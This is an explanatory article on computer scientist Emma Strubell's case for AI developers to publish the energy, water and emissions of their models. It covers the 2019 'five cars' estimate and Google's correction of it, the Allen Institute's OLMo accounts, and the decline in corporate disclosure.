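# Emma Strubell on environmental transparency and disclosure by AI developers

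## What Strubell asks AI developers to disclose

Emma Strubell is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who measures how much energy artificial intelligence uses and looks for ways to reduce it. They received their doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2019 and have held research posts at Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Emma Strubell*. Strubell's website also lists a post as visiting scientist at the Allen Institute, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its language models openly. In 2019 they led what *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) describes as the first scientific article to quantify the energy and emissions of training AI models.

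Strubell argues that AI developers should measure and publish the energy and water their models use and the greenhouse gas emissions they cause, from the first experiments through training to everyday use, and that chip makers should do the same for their hardware. Strubell's reason is that sensible policy on data centres needs "a much better understanding of the actual drivers of that energy use", as they put it in Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Using AI in Energy Applications at CMU Showcases the Frontier*, and the companies hold most of the data. Carnegie Mellon also describes Strubell as a proponent of advancing AI, and they work on AI for materials science themselves.

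Strubell rarely asks for disclosure alone. Most of the detail in the request comes from papers they co-wrote, chiefly with Sasha Luccioni, who was a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face when the two began working together, and Jacob Morrison of the Allen Institute.

### Energy, emissions and water

A language model uses electricity in three stages. During development, which comes before the main training run, developers train many trial versions to choose settings and data, and some of those runs fail. Training is the computation that produces the finished model, and inference is running that model to answer a request. The electricity used in all three stages causes operational emissions. Making the hardware and buildings, including mining the materials, causes embodied emissions.

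Energy and emissions are different quantities, and Strubell's papers report both. Energy depends on the hardware and the amount of computation. Emissions depend also on how the local grid makes its electricity. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, which Strubell co-wrote, convert one into the other with a short formula:

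CO2e = E × PUE × CI

CO2e, carbon dioxide equivalent, is a single unit for the warming effect of all greenhouse gases. E is the electricity the computers draw. PUE, power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity divided by the part that reaches the computers, so a PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overhead add 20%. CI is carbon intensity, the CO2e emitted per unit of electricity, which varies by place and hour. Water use is calculated the same way, with CI replaced by the litres that evaporate per kilowatt-hour (kWh), partly in the data centre's cooling system and partly at the power stations.

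A model that uses more electricity can have lower reported emissions, as two of the Allen Institute's models show. The institute trained one version of its OLMo 7B model on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power. That run used 149 megawatt-hours (MWh), and the institute counted its emissions as zero. A twin model used 114 MWh and emitted 70 tonnes. A developer that published only emissions would hide this difference in electricity use.

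Luccioni gave another reason as a guest alongside Strubell on Bender and Hanna's (2023) podcast episode, *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*. Similar hardware doing similar work uses similar energy wherever it is located, so outsiders can compare energy figures directly, whereas a company can always respond to a carbon estimate by saying it uses a cleaner grid.

### From training time to the cost of use

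Strubell's request for disclosure was much narrower at first, and was addressed to other researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) recommended that anyone proposing a model for others to retrain should report the training time, the computing resources, and how sensitive the model is to its hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose by trial before training. They wanted a standard measure of training time that does not depend on the hardware, such as the number of arithmetic operations until the model stops improving, and a standard measure of sensitivity, such as how much results vary across settings. Their other recommendations concerned shared computing for academics and more efficient hardware and algorithms, and they did not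 ask companies to publish emissions.

A case study in the same paper shows why sensitivity to settings matters. Strubell and colleagues analyzed the logs of an earlier project of Strubell's, a model that parses sentences. Over 172 days the team had run 4,789 training jobs, equal to 27 years of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU). Training the model once would have cost $52 to $175 in rented computing, while the whole project would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000. A reader who knew only the cost of the final run would have missed nearly all of the project's cost. This finding received less notice than the paper's estimate that one automated search for a model design emitted as much carbon as five cars in their lifetimes, which Google disputed. By the time Google researchers sought Strubell's comments on a draft of their reply, Strubell was asking companies for disclosure.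 Strubell recalled on the podcast asking the researchers to "report the actual numbers".

Strubell's focus had also widened from making models to using them. In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) ran 88 models on ten tasks, with three datasets each, and recorded the energy used and carbon emitted per 1,000 inferences. They used the same type of GPU in Amazon's Oregon data centre region and repeated each set of runs ten times. On average, 1,000 inferences took 0.002 kWh for classifying text, 0.047 kWh for generating text and 2.9 kWh for generating images. Image generation therefore used over a thousand times as much energy as text classification, the task that used the least.

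The choice of model also affected emissions. A small model built only to judge whether a text is positive or negative emitted 0.32 grams of CO2e per 1,000 queries, while BLOOMz-7B, a general-purpose model, emitted 4.67 grams on text classification. Someone choosing between two such products would want to know this but usually has no way to find out.

Luccioni and colleagues could also calculate when the energy used for inference overtakes the energy used for training, but only for the BLOOM family of models, whose developers had shared their training logs. BLOOMz-7B took about 59,000 kWh to train and fine-tune and 0.0001 kWh per inference, so inference matches training after roughly 590 million requests. A service with ten million users a day, each sending one request, would reach that number in two months. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that making the comparison for other models would require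 developers to be more open about the energy used in both training and inference.

Strubell discussed these results in Marketplace's *Greater, newer AI models come with environmental impacts* (2024). They said that generating an image can take as much energy as fully charging a smartphone, and that a chat response takes "a little bit less", closer to 16% of a charge. The paper's text figure is for 1,000 responses, so the remark as printed overstates the energy of a single response a thousandfold. The most efficient text-generation model used 9% of a charge per 1,000 responses, assuming 0.022 kWh per charge, or about 16% with the 0.012 kWh assumed in an earlier version of the paper. The image figure is correct per image, at least for the least efficient model and with the older phone value; with the newer value, an image takes half a charge. On the paper's averages, an image took some 60 times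 the energy of a text response.

Marketplace printed an edited transcript, so the mistake may not be Strubell's. Even the corrected number does not describe ChatGPT, which the interview mentions, because it comes from openly available models writing ten tokens, or word fragments, at a time.

Elsewhere in the interview, Strubell also mentioned the water used to cool data centres and make hardware, often in places where water is scarce, and the mining of rare earth minerals. They doubted that efficiency would be enough because of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes a service cheaper, its use grows, and the growth cancels some or all of the saving. If that is right, energy per request is of limited value without the number of requests, which only the company running the service has.

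### The OLMo accounts

The Allen Institute's accounts of its own models give the clearest picture of what a full disclosure would look like. Morrison and colleagues covered a series of OLMo models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. They logged the power of one server several times a second during each run and multiplied by the number of servers, whereas many earlier reports had assumed that GPUs run at maximum power throughout. They took the overhead figures from the data centre operators and the carbon intensity from the local utility in Texas and from state averages in Iowa.

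Development used 459 MWh over 813 runs, and the final training runs used 913 MWh. Including hardware manufacture, the series emitted 493 tonnes of CO2e and consumed 2,769 kilolitres of water. Development emitted about half as much as training, or about a third of the total. Strubell and co-authors believed nobody had published this share for a large language model before.

Several entries were still estimates:

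- **Manufacture.** Nvidia does not publish the footprint of its GPUs. The team borrowed a carbon figure from a study of an earlier model, derived the water from an estimate of a chip maker's use per square centimetre, and assumed that 0.1% of a GPU's mass is rare earth metal.
- **Inference.** The institute did not deploy the models, so the team simulated use with 2,400 prompts on a single GPU. OLMo 2 7B would match the emissions of its training after anything from one billion to 21 billion requests, depending on how closely the requests arrive together.
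- **Other parts of the server.** The team measured only the GPUs, so the energy totals are a lower bound.

They left out transport and the disposal of old hardware. Because they published the factors they used, readers can find a modest error that a total alone would not have revealed. The carbon and water figures for OLMo 2 13B both imply about 288 MWh, but the listed figure is 230 MWh, and the data centre's 12% overhead is too small to explain the gap.

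On the 2023 podcast, Strubell said that they and Luccioni had looked into water, rare earth minerals and embodied emissions but reached something of a dead end, because that information was "even more proprietary and locked down" than data on the energy used by machine learning. Strubell noted that Nvidia does not disclose how much palladium its chips contain, or whether they contain any. Strubell suspected that these impacts might be much worse than those of energy use, particularly for human rights where the mining takes place. Their own work focuses on operational emissions partly because outsiders can at least try to estimate them.

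### The request in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Strubell told Carnegie Mellon University that the first step is to agree on what counts as AI, and then to measure and report its energy use. They added that academics lack data on which workloads data centres run. Energy figures for individual models would not fill that gap, because they don't show how a data centre's electricity is divided between AI and other uses. Three months later, as disclosure was falling, *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-authored, addressed its recommendations to developers and policymakers together.

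*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far. It covers Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Some of these are reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The table compares the paper's totals with those of the 2025 account.

| Stage | OLMo, 2025: CO2e (tonnes) | OLMo, 2025: water (kilolitres) | Olmo 3, 2026: CO2e (tonnes) | Olmo 3, 2026: water (kilolitres) |
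|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 159 | 843 | 2,757 | 10,714 |
| Final training runs | 312 | 1,921 | 647 | 2,512 |
| Generating synthetic training data | no separate figure | no separate figure | 675 | 2,621 |
| Hardware manufacture | 22 | 5 | 172 | 40 |
| Total | 493 | 2,769 | 4,251 | 15,887 |

Part of the reported growth in emissions comes from a change in how they were calculated. The 2026 paper multiplies GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other equipment, while the 2025 paper does not. Applying the same factor to both reduces the increase from more than eightfold to about fivefold.

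Development now takes 82.2% of the computing, excluding the synthetic data. Morrison, Smith and Strubell compare this with "approximately 50%" of total compute in the earlier work, but the 2025 paper put development at half of *training*. Measured in GPU-hours, the unit of the newer figure, the earlier share was about 41%, so the rise is steeper than they state. The new share does not seem unique to one laboratory, since they cite a separate estimate, based on company finances, that final training runs take only 10–23% of research computing budgets at three major AI companies.

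Much of the new energy use comes after the main training run. To turn the 32-billion-parameter base into a reasoning model, the institute had it produce practice answers averaging over 10,000 tokens and reinforced the good ones. This last phase used 17 times the energy of the equivalent phase for the ordinary instruction-following version. A developer that reported only the main run would leave this phase out.

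Strubell and co-authors end the paper with four requests. They ask developers to report every stage of the pipeline, to include development, if only as a multiple of the final run, and to give the data centre's overhead, water use, type of cooling and sources of power, which determine whether the same computation has a modest or a severe impact. They also ask GPU manufacturers to publish the footprint of making their chips. They argue that their own accounts refute the claim that such reporting is impractical. That seems right for training and development, and a company with far more staff could hardly claim it is too difficult. The accounts are weaker evidence for inference, since the institute had no commercial service to meter.

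As of July 2026, no law required companies to detail many of these figures, and companies followed no common standard for those they did publish, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026).

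## Why Strubell says outside estimates cannot replace developers' figures

Strubell made their name by estimating, from the outside, what other people's models emit. Their case for disclosure is largely a case against having to rely on such estimates. Some of it comes from Strubell's own remarks and some from *Misinformation by Omission*, which they wrote with Luccioni and colleagues. Put together, it runs as follows:

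1. Outsiders have to guess which chips a developer used, where the chips ran and how much work they did.
2. The guesses can be far off.
3. The resulting numbers spread without their caveats.
4. Only the developer has the real figures.
5. Therefore the developer should publish them.

Much of the evidence comes from one of Strubell's own numbers, which was 88 times too high.

### The "five cars" estimate

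The number appeared in the 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues. It concerns a neural architecture search, an automated procedure that trains thousands of candidate model designs and keeps the best. Google researchers had used one to find the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They had not published the energy it took, so Strubell and colleagues worked it out with the formula they used throughout the paper:

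energy (kWh) = 1.58 × hours × (CPU watts + memory watts + number of GPUs × watts per GPU) ÷ 1,000

CO2e (pounds) = 0.954 × energy (kWh)

The 1.58 is the average PUE of data centres in 2018, and 0.954 is the average pounds of CO2 emitted per kWh of American electricity.

The hours took more guesswork. Google's researchers had reported that the search ran for 979 million training steps in total. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step in training the big version of the original Transformer, which had needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. At that rate the search would have kept an eight-GPU server busy for 274,120 hours. They put the server's power at 1,515.43 watts, which gives:

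1.58 × 274,120 × 1,515.43 ÷ 1,000 = 656,347 kWh

0.954 × 656,347 = 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes

An average car, including its fuel, emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime by the paper's reckoning, hence "five cars".

### Google's correction

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues replied with the actual figures in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Most of the team worked at Google, and it included everyone who had run the search. The search had used 200 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 6.8 days in a Georgia data centre, with a measured average power draw of 208 watts per chip. It consumed 7.5 MWh and emitted 3.2 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about 6% of one car's lifetime emissions. The table breaks down the difference.

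| Input | Assumed in 2019 | Google's account | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained in each trial | Big Transformer | Smaller base Transformer | 2.3 times |
| Text processed per step | Full batch, on eight chips | One-eighth of that, on one chip | 8 times |
| Computation per unit of energy | P100 GPU | TPU v2 | 3.3 times |
| Data centre overhead (PUE) | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times |
| Carbon intensity | US average | Georgia data centre, close to the US average | Almost none |

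The energy estimate was too high by the same factor of 88 as the carbon estimate, so cleaner electricity explains none of the gap. Comparing energy instead of carbon, as Luccioni recommended on Bender and Hanna's podcast, would not have helped.

The first two rows, which multiply to 18.7, account for most of the error. To save time and money, the search had tested its candidates on a small stand-in task, but Strubell and colleagues assumed the trials were full size. The information was public, but Patterson and colleagues conceded that their colleagues' paper had scattered it across several subsections, which made the true emissions hard to determine.

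The 2019 paper also contained evidence of the misreading. It listed the same search as taking either 274,120 hours on eight GPUs or 32,623 hours on one TPU, a 67-fold difference in chip-hours. Google's figures imply that the TPU was only about 3.6 times as fast as a GPU. The rest of the difference arose because the TPU row used the small model's training time, while the GPU row used the big model's.

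One of the guesses was too low rather than too high. Strubell and colleagues had assumed 189 watts per GPU, but Google measured 271 to 296 watts on similar work. Google's figures were higher partly because they included more of the equipment in the rack.

### Strubell's answer

On the podcast, Strubell accepted that the estimate was wrong about "this specific sort of one thing at Google" but defended how the team had arrived at it. The paper had stated the hardware and carbon intensity it assumed, and its table left the emissions of TPUs blank because nobody outside Google knew how much power they drew. Strubell called the episode a "wonderful example" of why transparency matters, because Google had not disclosed the numbers and was then upset by the result when outsiders tried to estimate them.

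The paper supports Strubell's account of the hardware and the blank cells. But this defence covers only the chips and the data centre, which account for a factor of about five, and not the size of the trials, which the paper presented as a plain conversion of Google's reported steps rather than as an assumption. Google therefore established the true figure for the search, and also showed that misreading caused more of the error than secrecy did.

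Strubell's broader point still holds, because a single line giving the energy used would have prevented both errors. Patterson and colleagues drew the same lesson and asked researchers to publish energy and CO2e in their papers on large models, rather than rely on others to estimate them later.

At Strubell's suggestion, their reply also supplied some of the missing data, including figures for five large language models that Strubell now cites. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, used 1,287 MWh and emitted an estimated 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed 284. Luccioni and colleagues cite company reports of much higher emissions for later models, with 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma family and 11,390 for Meta's Llama 3 family. Although the "five cars" estimate was badly wrong about the search, it soon proved too low as a warning about the scale of training large models.

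### The forecast of shrinking emissions

In a second Google paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade if the whole field adopted four practices: efficient model designs, chips built for machine learning, cloud data centres, and sites with clean power. They calculated that the four together had cut the emissions from training a model as good as the original Transformer 747-fold in four years. They also reported that machine learning had used a steady 10–15% of Google's energy, based on one week in April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021.

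Strubell said on the podcast that the paper did not support its title. Strubell's main objection was Jevons' paradox, the strong form of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency raises total consumption. Strubell thought the Google team seemed unaware of the idea, which was not quite fair. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, the team acknowledged that cheaper training might lead more people to train models and so increase energy use. The team called this a better risk than continuing with inefficient models, but did not estimate its size.

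The steady share is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to the two papers' figures, Google's total energy use rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020. If machine learning's share of that total stayed constant, its consumption also grew by about a quarter that year, even though Google was presumably following its own advice.

Later evidence mostly favours Strubell. *Counting Carbon* (2023), which Luccioni co-wrote, found no consistent rise in emissions across tasks in a sample of 95 models, and emissions from translation models had fallen since 2019. But *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) concluded that efforts to reduce carbon emissions had failed to curb the impacts of training, and that replacing hardware often to gain efficiency shifts some of the impact to manufacturing. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated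 that annual training emissions from popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, rose from about 450 tonnes in 2020–2021 to more than 40,000 in 2024–2025.

None of this proves a rebound. Emissions could have grown because companies wanted more capable models regardless of the price of computing, and a count of currently popular models may favour recent ones. The forecast is also technically unresolved, since the decade is not over and nobody has shown that the whole field adopted the four practices.

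The possibility of a rebound is enough reason for developers to report totals as well as efficiency figures, because efficiency figures alone would not reveal one. Google's weekly measurements suggest that a company can produce totals if it wants to. The team metered the TPUs and GPUs and estimated the rest from records of which software was running on ordinary processors.

### How estimates lose their caveats

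Strubell and colleagues wrote the 2019 paper for specialists. According to *Misinformation by Omission*, the "five cars" figure spread more widely after one of the paper's authors tweeted a table containing the estimate. *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* picked it up, and it came to stand for the footprint of training any AI model, though the same paper had put the training of one small Transformer at 26 pounds of CO2 equivalent. The paper's opening table was partly responsible, because it lists the search behind the figure under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", just below the lifetime emissions of a car.

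Luccioni said on the podcast that, as a result, people who had run a simple statistical model on a laptop were accused of emitting five cars' worth of carbon, as were researchers using small models to study deforestation or improve climate predictions. Patterson and colleagues complained in 2022 that some academic papers had also confused the one-off search with training the model it found, which emitted 2.4 kg, or 120,000 times less. The 2.4 kg figure includes a credit for clean power that Google had bought on the local grid. Without the credit, the 2021 paper gives 14.3 kg, about 20,000 times less than the search.

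*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies that want to account for the AI they use, misstates the correction. It attributes the whole 88-fold gap to Google's data centre, hardware and grid. This leaves out the misread search, which accounts for most of the gap, and adds the grid, which made no difference.

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's energy use had an even weaker basis, because it contains no data about ChatGPT. Many articles state that one request uses about 3 watt-hours (Wh), ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced this to a 2023 Reuters interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and the article was about the expense of AI search. A commentary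 published that October multiplied the 0.3 Wh per search given in a 2009 Google blog post by Hennessy's ten to get 3 Wh.

Theo Alves da Costa, one of Strubell's co-authors, then examined 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53% repeated the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a search, and another 22% gave other precise figures, probably derived from it. Only 5% called for transparency or caution, and 9% still repeated "five cars", four years after Google's correction. The sample comes from a single search phrase, so it describes coverage of ChatGPT's energy use rather than of AI in general.

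Bad estimates might also discourage disclosure. On the podcast, Luccioni argued that once the public accepts a number, a company whose real figure is higher has no reason to correct it. *Misinformation by Omission* argues instead that exaggerated figures damage developers' reputations and make them more secretive. This second argument is less convincing, because a company whose real figure is lower would seem to have good reason to publish it.

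### How close outsiders can get

Estimation methods have improved since 2019, so the premise that outsiders cannot estimate well enough needs testing against the better ones. The worst estimates, though, are still very inaccurate. *The energy and environmental footprint of AI* (2025) ran the same type of query through four online calculators, and one gave a result more than 50 times higher than another. At least one of them must be far from the truth, and users cannot tell which.

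Emissions from training open models are much easier to estimate. Wang and colleagues start with the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which for a language model is roughly six times its parameters multiplied by the tokens of text it trains on. They multiply this by the energy the chip needs per operation, then adjust for overhead, delays and the carbon intensity of the region. They fill in anything a developer left out with typical values from better-documented models. For 292 models whose developers had disclosed emissions, about 74% of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the disclosed value and 82% within a factor of three. They estimated 8,176 tonnes of emissions for the largest Llama 3.1 model, against Meta's 8,930, but only 1,010 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, against Meta's 1,900.

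That is far better than a factor of 88, but the test was generous. Wang and colleagues dropped disclosures they considered unreliable, along with the largest and smallest errors, before counting. Some of the disclosed values may also be estimates, since developers often multiply a chip's rated power by hours and an average carbon intensity instead of metering electricity use. An outside estimate that uses the same formula will tend to match such a value even if both are wrong.

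The method also depends on what developers release. Fewer than 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face come with any environmental figure, but many come with a parameter count, a description of the data or the type of chip. Wang and colleagues left out closed models, which often come with none of these. They also left out inference and the experiments that precede a final training run. Those experiments took most of the computing in the Allen Institute's latest account.

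The most serious attempt to estimate the energy use of closed models is CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which the Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026. The group measured more than 20 open models in over 2,400 test runs, varying the hardware and how the models handled requests, and used the results to project ranges for the energy use of closed models such as GPT and Claude. The group estimates that the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task more than 30-fold, and that a typical session with an agent, which carries out many steps on its own, uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat.

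CLEER's method is much more rigorous than multiplying a chairman's remark by a figure from a blog post, but nobody can check its estimates properly because the true values for most closed models are not public. The group calibrates its estimates against the few figures that companies have released, and calls the method "an estimate until there's something better". Google's Gemini needed separate treatment because it runs on TPUs, and outsiders have no accessible tool for measuring their energy use. Strubell and colleagues left table cells blank in 2019 for much the same reason.

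An estimate accurate to within a factor of two or three is enough to show that an agent uses far more energy than a chatbot, or that training a leading model emits thousands of tonnes rather than three. But it is too imprecise to rank two similar products or show whether a company became 30% more efficient last year, and it doesn't provide the number of requests needed to calculate a total. Strubell's premise is too strong if it means that outsiders can learn nothing useful, but it holds for comparing similar products and for totals.

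### Critics who also want disclosure

People who think the early estimates did harm often reach the same conclusion as Strubell. In *Rethinking Concerns About AI's Energy Use*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro (2024) called the 2019 figure "wildly incorrect" and complained that the press had largely ignored the correction. Castro also argued that cost would limit AI's energy use and that efficiency would keep improving. Even so, the report recommends energy transparency standards for AI models and voluntary commitments from the developers of the largest ones.

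Castro's table shows why outside estimates cannot replace developers' figures. Six of its figures for training energy are marked as inferred, and it has none for GPT-4. The inferred figure for GPT-2 is credited to Strubell and colleagues, although they had left GPT-2's energy use blank for lack of data.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* argues that disclosure would help the companies themselves. It cites research on open models which found that outside benchmarks can overstate inference energy by 4 to 20 times, because they miss the savings from handling many requests at once. A company that published its real figures would lower the emissions its customers report. The framework also acknowledges a reason for secrecy, which is that batch sizes, hardware utilization and the number of tokens a model serves can all reveal something about a company's business.

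That objection is weaker for some figures than for others. Publishing the energy a model uses per token would reveal fairly little about how the company achieved it, and would replace much of the guesswork in a method like CLEER. Total energy use is more sensitive, because anyone who has both the total and the energy per token can work out how heavily customers use the model.

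## The decline in disclosure and Strubell's response

AI developers published more about their models' energy use and emissions around 2022 than three years later, though they never published much. The main evidence comes from *Misinformation by Omission*, a June 2025 paper by Strubell and three co-authors. One of the co-authors, Boris Gamazaychikov, then at the software company Salesforce, ran the analysis.

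### The analysis of 754 models

Gamazaychikov took all 754 models from 2010 to the first quarter of 2025 in a database of notable AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI. The models were sorted using the database and whatever the developer had released with each model, such as a paper, an announcement or a model card, which describes how the developer made and tested the model. Disclosure was direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and indirect if it released training compute figures or the model's weights (its parameters), from which outsiders can estimate the impact. All other models were classed as having no disclosure.

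From 2010 to 2018, 17% of the notable models had indirect disclosure and none had direct disclosure. Disclosure improved from 2019, as awareness of AI's footprint grew and more developers released their models' weights. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022 at 10% of that year's models and then fell sharply. By early 2025, most of the notable models again had no disclosure.

Developers also disclosed no environmental information for 83% of the models from 2010 to 2018, so the recent decline followed a brief and rather low peak. The current lack of disclosure is worse than that of the 2010s because models now use vastly more computing.

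Epoch AI lists models that were state of the art, highly cited or historically important, so the sample leaves out thousands of minor ones. As commercial products replace academic work on the list, the share of models with disclosure can fall even if no company changes what it discloses. The list averages about 50 models a year, so if 2022 was a typical year, the 10% peak was about five models.

The categories are also generous. A developer can qualify for direct disclosure by multiplying a chip's rated power by a country's average carbon intensity, without measuring any electricity use, and can report emissions without reporting energy use. The paper's appendix gives emissions for Meta's Llama 3 models but a question mark for their electricity use. Indirect disclosure is looser still, since weights alone let outsiders measure the energy used for inference but not for training. The analysis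 therefore probably overstates how much useful information developers have released.

Luccioni and colleagues also looked at which models people were using, with May 2025 data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. Of the 20 most used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure, while two DeepSeek models and one Mistral model had indirect disclosure. Models with no disclosure handled 84% of tokens, those with indirect disclosure 14% and those with direct disclosure 2%.

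The paper concludes that most users of language models have no information about the models' environmental impact. That is very likely true, but the OpenRouter figures count tokens rather than people, and a few heavy users can account for many tokens. The figures also exclude the developers' own apps, including ChatGPT. Since the most popular of those apps run on closed models, the share of all use involving models with no disclosure was probably higher than 84%.

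### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A separate team reached a similar result with a different method. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. Ten of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their flagship models. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the energy and water used in training. Meta reported emissions of 1,999 tonnes, and zero after counting its purchases of clean energy.

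The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, partly because the test was harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged. The number of companies that submitted reports about themselves also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025. The team had to score the other six companies it assessed in 2025 from public documents.

The Israeli developer AI21 Labs is one case where disclosure declined regardless of the scoring. In 2024 it disclosed that training had used 570,000 to 760,000 kWh and emitted 2 to 300 tonnes of CO2e. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure. The emissions range was hardly informative because its top value was 150 times the bottom one, but the energy range was narrow enough to be useful.

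### Trade secrets and food labels

Luccioni and colleagues suggest that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may have set off the decline. OpenAI said very little about how it had trained the model, or even how large it was, and other companies increasingly treated their models as commercial products too. The timing fits, but Luccioni and colleagues did not test this explanation. Wan and colleagues add that companies that have spent heavily on computing may see it as their main advantage over rivals and deliberately keep quiet about it.

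Gamazaychikov, who has since co-founded the Sustainable AI Group, described the same motive to Axios in July 2026 as "a bit of a reluctance to share" in a competitive market. The 2025 paper argues that companies in other competitive industries still disclose information. Food companies list their ingredients, and healthcare companies disclose side effects and prices.

The food comparison works well for some figures. A list of ingredients shows a buyer what is in the jar without giving a rival the recipe. Similarly, publishing the energy a model uses per request would inform users without revealing how to build the model. But food labels don't list how many jars the company sold, so they offer no precedent for disclosing the more sensitive totals that Strubell also wants.

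Another difference is that ingredients and side effects concern the buyer's own health, whereas emissions mostly harm other people. The energy label on a refrigerator is a closer comparison, but the buyer pays the electricity bill and so has a selfish reason to read it, which someone with a monthly chatbot subscription lacks. Customers may therefore press AI companies less than they press food companies, and even food companies did not adopt their labels through customer pressure alone, since governments require them. A legal duty also removes the disadvantage of being the only company to publish, so the analogy supports regulation better than it supports an appeal to developers' goodwill, although the paper recommends both.

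IBM and Writer are better evidence than jars of food that AI developers can disclose and still compete, because they are AI companies. But they are imperfect examples, since both sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies are consistently more open than those that sell to consumers. They also found that developers were most secretive about the models that Epoch AI estimates took the most computing to train. Google is a stronger example because it competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic and still published an energy figure.

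### Figures for a single prompt

Google's figure was one of three that leading developers released in the summer of 2025. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an aside on his blog that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh and a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). In July, the French company Mistral published a life-cycle study of its Mistral Large 2 model. In August, Google published a technical paper on the median text prompt in its Gemini apps.

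| | OpenAI | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure covers | "Average query" | Median text prompt | Reply of 400 tokens |
| Electricity | 0.34 Wh | 0.24 Wh | no figure |
| CO2e | no figure | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.32 ml | 0.26 ml | 45 ml |
| Training | no figure | no figure | 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, including 18 months of use |

The OpenAI figure is the hardest to interpret. Taft (2025) reports in *How Much Energy Does AI Use?* that Altman did not say what counts as an average query, or whether the number includes image generation, training or server cooling. OpenAI did not answer a request for details. Luccioni told Taft that Altman could have made the number up. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed finally having a real number but noted that much was missing.

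Google explained its method. Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the company metered the electricity in its working data centres and included a share of the emissions from making the hardware. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*, called Google's estimate the most transparent yet from a big AI company. *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025), from Sustainability by Numbers, points out that critics can challenge a method once a company has set it out, which they cannot do when a chief executive gives only a number.

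Some of those challenges are easy to make. Google lowers its emissions figure to account for clean power it has bought. Its figures of 0.03 g of CO2e and 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt work out to 125 g per kWh, whereas the American average that Strubell and colleagues used in 2019 was 433 g. At that average, a prompt would emit about 0.10 g, more than three times the published figure. Google's water figure counts only water used at the data centre and leaves out water used at power stations.

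Mistral's emissions per reply are 38 times Google's per prompt. The difference may come from a less efficient model, longer replies or different accounting. Outsiders cannot tell which because Mistral gave no electricity figure.

Strubell appears to have made no public comment on any of the three releases. The assessment below applies criteria Strubell has published with co-authors, and is not their own verdict. Luccioni and colleagues ask developers to state the hardware, its location, the sources of electricity, the uncertainty of the measurements and how they divide shared energy use between models. The 2026 account of Olmo 3 adds that developers should cover every stage, including the experiments before the final training run. Altman's sentence meets almost none of these criteria. Google's paper does well on measurement but omits training and development. Mistral's study includes training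 but lacks an electricity figure, which is a serious gap.

The 2025 analysis set a low bar for direct disclosure. If OpenAI had put Altman's sentence in a model's launch announcement, that model would have qualified.

### What an average leaves out

Some unusual prompts use far more energy than a figure for a typical prompt would suggest. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated that a query with about 200 pages of text attached would need almost 40 Wh. If one prompt in a hundred used 40 Wh and the rest used Google's 0.24 Wh, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 0.64 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then miss more than 60% of the electricity.

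Agents make the problem worse. In January 2026 Willison reported one heavy user's estimate that a day with the coding agent Claude Code was equivalent to 4,400 typical queries. Google's figure covers text prompts in a chat app, so it doesn't include this kind of work.

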